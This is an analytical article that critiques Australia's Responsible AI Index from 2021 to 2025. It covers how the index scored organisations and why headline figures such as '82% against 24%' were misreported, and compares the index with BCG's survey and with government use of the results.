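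Ethical AI Advisory and Gradient Institute both offered training and advice on responsible AI, so a survey showing that most organisations needed help was good publicity for them. The sponsors, IAG and Telstra, had less to gain from a poor result because they were large Australian companies using AI, and the headline was unflattering to them and to business in general.

The scoring is better evidence of good faith. The index's makers could have reported a more alarming mean, 29 instead of 62, by counting only the actions. Instead, they gave most of the weight to self-ratings, which made organisations look better.

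### What did surveys abroad find?

In March 2021, some months before the Australian launch, the management consultancy BCG published *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?*, based on answers from executives at 1,034 large organisations in six regions, one of them Australia and New Zealand. BCG classed 14% of the organisations as lagging, 34% as developing, 31% as advanced and 21% as leading.

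BCG's 21% and the Australian index's 8% measure different things, so they don't show that Australia was behind. BCG's organisations all had at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue, while the Australian index accepted organisations with 20 employees. BCG also had no pass mark like the index's 80. It asked 21 questions about seven areas, such as fairness and data governance, and used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups organisations with similar answers. It called the group with the most favourable answers "Leading", but a different set of organisations would have produced different groups.

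BCG's other result is closer to the Australian one. Before BCG scored the detailed questions, executives gave an overall verdict on their organisation's progress. Of these executives, 35% said it had fully implemented a responsible AI programme, 52% said it had partially implemented one, 11% said it had only defined principles and 2% said it had made no progress. BCG compared these verdicts with the stages it had worked out from the 21 answers, and found that 55% of organisations were less advanced than their executives believed. The share was 54% among organisations whose executives claimed full implementation.

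BCG's comparison shows that people answer one broad question more favourably than 21 narrow ones, which is also the pattern in the Australian survey. Because the same executive answered both, the comparison can't show how well any organisation managed its AI. BCG nevertheless announced the result as organisations believing that their maturity "is higher than it is".

Reuel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored companies separately on organisational measures, such as governance and training, and operational measures, meaning safeguards in the AI systems themselves. About 9% of companies reached the top level for organisational measures, but only 0.8% did for operational measures, and none did for both. Companies in all three surveys seem to find it easier to adopt policies, or to approve of their own conduct, than to put specific safeguards in place.

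### The 2022 edition: better ratings, fewer actions

The four editions fall into two pairs:

| Edition | Respondents | What earned points | Mean score | Top segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 416 | 16 self-ratings and 13 actions | 61.6 | Maturing (80+), 8% |
| 2022 | 439 | The same | 62.1 | Maturing (80+), 3% |
| 2024 | 413 | 38 practices, in place or planned | 44 | Leading (70+), 8% |
| 2025 | 418 | 45 practices, in place or planned | 43 | Leading (70+), 12% |

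The half-point rise in 2022 is too small to indicate a real change. The Maturing segment fell from 33 organisations to 15, a larger drop than chance would usually produce between two random samples. The Planning segment also shrank, from 20% to 14%, while Initiating grew from 34% to 46%, so scores moved closer to the middle.

The mean index score rose slightly even though organisations reported taking fewer actions. The average number of actions fell from 3.75 to about 3.0, which lowered the mean by roughly 1.5 points, but higher self-ratings raised it by about 2 points. On 14 of the 16 statements, a larger share of respondents than in 2021 rated their organisation 7 or more.

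Most of the drop in reported actions probably came from having different respondents, or from respondents ticking fewer boxes. The survey asked whether the organisation *had done* each thing, and an organisation that had reviewed a database for bias by 2021 had still reviewed it in 2022. The true share could fall if many newcomers to AI joined the group, but the proportion of respondents not yet using AI was about the same in both years. Fifth Quadrant called the drop concerning and suggested that organisations might have come to appreciate how hard responsible AI is, but the question's wording makes that explanation difficult to accept. The drop averaged about six percentage points per action, which is a useful guide to how far any single 2021 figure could be off.

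### Where did "82% against 24%" come from?

The best-known numbers from the index come from the 2022 edition. In its executive summary, Fifth Quadrant paired one statement with one action for each of the government's eight AI Ethics Principles. For fairness, 79% agreed they had robust systems to minimise unfair treatment, and 26% had reviewed their algorithms for bias. For accountability, 85% agreed their leaders could be held accountable for the impact of AI, and 23% had engaged those leaders on responsible AI. Across the eight pairs, agreement averaged 82% and action 24%, a 58-point difference that Fifth Quadrant called the "action gap".

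Both numbers are averages over eight questions, but they were soon reported as shares of businesses. CSIRO (2023), which coordinated the National AI Centre at the time, announced that 82% of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly but that "less than 24 per cent had actual measures in place". iTnews' *Many Australian businesses stuck in building responsible AI programs* repeated the 82% figure.

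CSIRO's version can't be right. Reviewing algorithms for bias was one of the eight measures, and 26% of organisations had done it, so the share with at least one measure must have been 26% or more. It could have been far higher if different organisations had taken different measures.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as agreement. The 82% includes everyone who chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Only about 31% on average chose "strongly agree", and counting only those answers reduces the gap to 7 points. Some of the pairs are also loosely matched. Fifth Quadrant paired complying with privacy and security regulations with hiring technical consultants, but a company with a competent legal and security team may not need consultants to comply.

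Organisations were still doing too little practical work on responsible AI in 2022. Those already using AI had adopted an average of 3.6 of the 15 responsible AI practices listed in that year's questionnaire.

### Why 44 in 2024 is not a fall from 62

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) dropped self-ratings from the score. It listed 38 practices in five areas, and gave an organisation two points for each practice in place and one for each it planned to adopt in the next 12 months. Each area was worth 20 points of the total. The segments became Emerging (0–24), Developing (25–49), Implementing (50–69) and Leading (70 and over), so "Developing" meant something different than in 2021. Organisations that only intended to use AI could no longer take part. Fifth Quadrant warned that most of the 2024 data could not be compared with earlier years.

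The mean of 44 mostly reflects the loss of the self-ratings, which had made up about 54 of the 62 points in 2021. Practice seems to have improved on the few items that stayed similar. The share of organisations that had developed materials to explain their AI's inputs and decisions rose from 26% in 2022 to 39% in 2024. Leaving out organisations that only intended to use AI would have raised the 2022 figure to 29% at most, so the change in eligibility explains little of the increase.

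The new score is a clear improvement, but it counts planned practices as well as adopted ones. Going by the published charts, about 11 of the 44 points came from plans. An organisation that had adopted none of the 38 practices but said it planned to adopt them all would score 50 and fall in the Implementing segment. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the practices.

Fifth Quadrant again compared agreement with practice, this time finding 78% agreement and 29% average take-up. The gap had narrowed from 58 points to 49, but only two of the eight practices were the same as in 2022, so the change is weak evidence of progress. In *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* (2024), the industry minister, Ed Husic, announced that 78% of businesses thought their use of AI was safe and responsible, but that they were right "in only 29 per cent of cases". The 29% was the average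 take-up of the eight practices, and the survey had not tested whether any business's belief was correct.

### The 2025 results

For the 2025 edition, Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 organisations in April and May and extended the list to 45 practices to match the ten "guardrails" of the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The mean score was 43. Emerging organisations made up 17% of the sample, Developing 48%, Implementing 23% and Leading 12%.

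The Leading segment had grown from 33 organisations to 50, about the largest increase that chance alone could plausibly explain. On average, organisations had adopted about 14 of the 45 practices, or 32%, almost exactly the same proportion as in 2024.

The most common practice was keeping full documentation of how they developed their AI, which 49% of organisations did. The least common was assessing a vendor's claims about the performance of its AI, which 21% did, although 67% used systems from outside vendors. Organisations with at least four years' experience of AI had an average score of 54, compared with 42 for those with less. Those with 1,000 or more employees averaged 47, and those with 20 to 99 averaged 40.

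Fifth Quadrant also asked respondents to rate their organisation's performance on nine of the ten guardrails, and compared the share who gave a rating of 8 or more out of 10 with the share whose organisation had adopted related practices. Where a guardrail has two ratings and two practices, the table shows averages.

| Guardrail | Rated 8 or more | Had adopted the practice | Difference | Gap as published |
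|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 58% | 23% | 35 | 35 |
| Data governance | 59% | 30% | 29 | 25 |
| Contestability | 57% | 30% | 27 | 27 |
| Accountability | 50.5% | 24.5% | 26 | 27 |
| Testing and monitoring | 55% | 32.5% | 22.5 | 33 |
| Stakeholder engagement | 51% | 29% | 22 | 23 |
| Risk management | 51% | 30% | 21 | 21 |
| Transparency | 54% | 41% | 13 | 13 |
| Compliance | 52% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 10 |

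Two of the published gaps don't match the figures beside them. The larger error is in testing and monitoring, which Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) lists among the areas with the most pronounced gaps. When the gaps are recalculated from those figures, testing and monitoring ranks only fifth. Human oversight has the largest gap in both the published and recalculated results.

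These gaps look much smaller than the earlier 58 and 49 points, mainly because a rating of 8 is a stricter test than simple agreement. In the same 2025 survey, agreement with the eight statements about the ethics principles still averaged 80%.

In 2025, respondents rated their organisation's capability to design and build a responsible AI system from 0 to 10. Emerging organisations, which averaged 16 out of 100 on the index, gave themselves 6.5, while Leading organisations, which averaged 81, gave themselves 8.0. The two groups' self-ratings thus differed far less than their reported practices. If the same was true in 2021, the self-ratings that made up three quarters of that year's score did little to separate organisations that practised responsible AI from those that didn't.

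### The self-assessment tool

In 2026 Fifth Quadrant published results from nearly 250 organisations that had used its online self-assessment tool. Their average score was 44. Fifth Quadrant argued that this was "a fair reading of the national picture" because two samples had scored within a point of each other.

Tool users and respondents to the 2025 survey had the same average score, but the two groups differed in most other respects, so the match could be a coincidence. Among tool users, 31% were Emerging and 21% Leading, compared with 17% and 12% in the survey. The tool users' weakest area was fairness, while the survey respondents' was accountability. More tool users had engaged their business leaders on responsible AI (53%, compared with 28% in the survey), but fewer had reviewed their training data and algorithms for bias (32%, compared with 41%).

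Tool users had also chosen to assess themselves. Some probably did so because they were proud of their work and others because they were worried about it, which would explain why so many were at the two ends. They rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, well below the 7.4 for capability in the 2025 survey. The questions may have differed, and people looking for advice also have less reason to flatter themselves than people answering a panel survey.

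### How has the government used the index?

In the March 2023 briefing, officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told the minister that the index was an opportunity to "benchmark the success of our policies and initiatives". Their example was the Responsible AI Network, which the National AI Centre had recently launched to improve industry practice. They reported little change in overall performance since 2021 and greater awareness of the ethics principles. Their summary left out the fall in all 13 actions, although the attached report described it as concerning.

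Awareness was the easiest of these to use as a benchmark because the question stayed much the same. It rose from 57% in 2021 to 70% in 2022, and was 67% in 2024. The maturity score was a poor benchmark because it could rise when executives merely felt better about their organisations, as it did in 2022, and because the 2024 redesign removed the baseline.

The National AI Centre sponsored both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Husic released the 2024 results on the same day as the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and used them as evidence that businesses needed more guidance. The government's business website promotes the 2025 edition and the self-assessment tool in *Discover your responsible AI maturity*. Government sponsorship doesn't make the results wrong, but the government was paying for a survey it also used to argue for its policies.

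In the 2025 edition, 33% of organisations said they had the new standard in place. Such answers may overstate what organisations do in practice, because 81% of Emerging organisations said they had AI standards or guidelines of some kind, yet the Emerging group had adopted only four or five of the 45 practices on average. The Guidance for AI Adoption has since replaced the standard. If Fifth Quadrant rebuilds the index around the new guidance, the results will again be hard to compare with earlier years.
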